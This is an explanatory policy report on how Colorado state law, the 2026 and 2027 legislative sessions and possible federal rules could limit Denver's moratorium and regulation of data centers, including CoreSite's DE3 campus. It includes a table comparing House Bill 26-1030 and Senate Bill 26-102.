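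Residents have less bargaining power now that DE3 is almost ready to open. The city still has some, because CoreSite needs permits for its later buildings and has not ruled out asking for tax breaks on them. Residents have urged officials to refuse any incentives until the company accepts enforceable protections.

### How far home rule protects Denver

Under home rule, Denver's ordinances override conflicting state laws on purely local matters, while state law prevails on matters of statewide concern. Many subjects are both local and statewide, and on those the city can make its own rules as long as they do not conflict with the state's.

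Kevin Bommer of the Colorado Municipal League, which represents cities, told The Center Square that zoning in home rule cities is "a matter of local and municipal concern". But the Colorado General Assembly overrode local limits on the number of building permits in *House Bill 23-1255* (2023). The legislature has also declared vested rights a matter of statewide concern in *C.R.S. Section 24-68-101*, so Denver probably cannot use home rule to avoid them.

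Data centers are likely to count as a matter of both local and state concern, because their noise affects neighbors and their electricity demand affects a grid that serves many cities. If the legislature clearly overrode local bans on data centers, Denver could challenge the law in court, but it could not count on winning.

### Why the 2026 state bills failed

Neither of the two 2026 bills on data centers would have prevented Denver from writing its own rules. House Bill 26-1030 aimed to attract data centers with tax breaks, while Senate Bill 26-102 would have regulated large ones. The table's information on the House bill comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Data Center & Utility Modernization* (2026), which summarizes the bill as introduced. Its information on the Senate bill comes from accounts in The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session*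 (2026) and Colorado Coalition for Livable Climate's *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026).

| | House Bill 26-1030 | Senate Bill 26-102 |
|---|---|---|
| State taxes | No sales or use tax on qualifying purchases for 20 years, with a possible 10 more | No tax break |
| Main conditions | Invest $250 million within five years, create jobs and meet an efficiency standard | Build or buy enough renewable energy to cover annual use from 2031 |
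| Other customers' bills | Avoid raising other users' energy costs | Keep data center costs off consumers' bills |
| Local control | City taxes still apply unless the city opts in | Local zoning powers remain, but projects need public hearings whatever the zoning |

The Senate bill would have stopped the projects it covered from being approved without a hearing, but DE3 would probably have fallen below the bill's 30 MW threshold.

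Critics said the House bill offered generous tax breaks for decades with too little environmental regulation, Booth reported. Legislative staff estimated that the bill would cost the state at least $29 million a year. That loss would also have triggered a $106 million cut in tax credits for low-income people, according to The Colorado Sun. Both bills faced heavy lobbying, and a late attempt to combine them failed.

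Another explanation, from the Federation of American Scientists, is that people did not understand well enough how data centers affect communities and the environment. Better information might have helped, but it would not have settled the two sides' disagreement over whether the state should subsidize data centers at all.

### What lawmakers plan for 2027

*Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (Slevin, 2026) reports that lawmakers expect to consider everything from tax incentives to a moratorium in the new session. Colorado limits regular sessions to 120 days, so this one must end by 10 May 2027, 11 days before Denver's moratorium expires. The working group's advice is due the same month, so the group may have to write much of it before it knows what the state will do.

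#### A statewide moratorium

Representative Junie Joseph, a Democrat from Boulder, is drafting a proposal to pause new hyperscale data centers until the state adopts comprehensive regulations. The Denver Focal describes hyperscale centers as facilities that can need hundreds of megawatts. By that definition, the pause would not cover even CoreSite's full 66 MW campus. It would have little direct effect on building in Denver, but it could delay projects elsewhere that might raise Xcel customers' bills.

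The Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate, an environmental group, wants a much lower threshold of 20 MW for all the data centers on a site combined. A state pause with that threshold could delay CoreSite's later buildings even after Denver's moratorium ended.

New York has paused large data centers for up to a year while it writes rules to protect the environment and its power grid, according to the Associated Press's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

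#### A new version of the Senate bill

Senator Cathy Kipp and Representative Kyle Brown, who sponsored the 2026 Senate bill, are working on another bill. They have been talking to labor groups, developers and technology companies, but they declined to tell The Denver Focal how it might differ from the first.

A state law could do things Denver cannot, such as changing how utilities charge data centers for new power plants. It could also duplicate some city rules. If both governments required reports on energy and water, for example, Denver could accept the state's form and ask only for any information missing from it.

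The most important detail for Denver would be whether its rules could be stricter than the state's. If the state set only minimum standards, the city could still set a stricter limit on water use or noise, but under a uniform statewide standard it might have to drop any stricter rules. Kipp and Brown's last bill preserved local zoning powers, so they seem unlikely to propose a uniform standard.

#### Tax incentives

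Kipp expects a rival bill offering tax breaks, but she doubts it will be popular. Representative Alex Valdez, who proposed the incentives in 2026, will not be back because of term limits. An incentive bill would not necessarily override Denver's zoning, but it could encourage more companies to apply to build in the city.

Governor-elect Phil Weiser wants a data center bill to be among the first he signs. He is open to incentives in places that are losing coal plants, such as Pueblo, but his spokesperson said he does not want data centers forced on towns that oppose them. He is therefore unlikely to support a law overriding Denver's restrictions.

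#### Help for local governments

Lawmakers could also tell state officials to give cities a framework for regulating data centers, according to Bev Stables, a lobbyist for the Colorado Municipal League. The league counts at least 18 Colorado cities and towns with moratoriums. A state framework would help small towns most, because they have few planners and lawyers. Denver could still use the state's definitions and measurement methods, which would make it easier to compare data centers in different cities. But the city would probably have to extend its moratorium to wait for them.

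### Federal limits

Congress could also restrict what Denver does. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 already limits cities' power to refuse cell towers. A similar federal law on data centers could override both city and state siting rules. Home rule would not protect Denver, because it comes from the state constitution, which cannot override a valid federal law.
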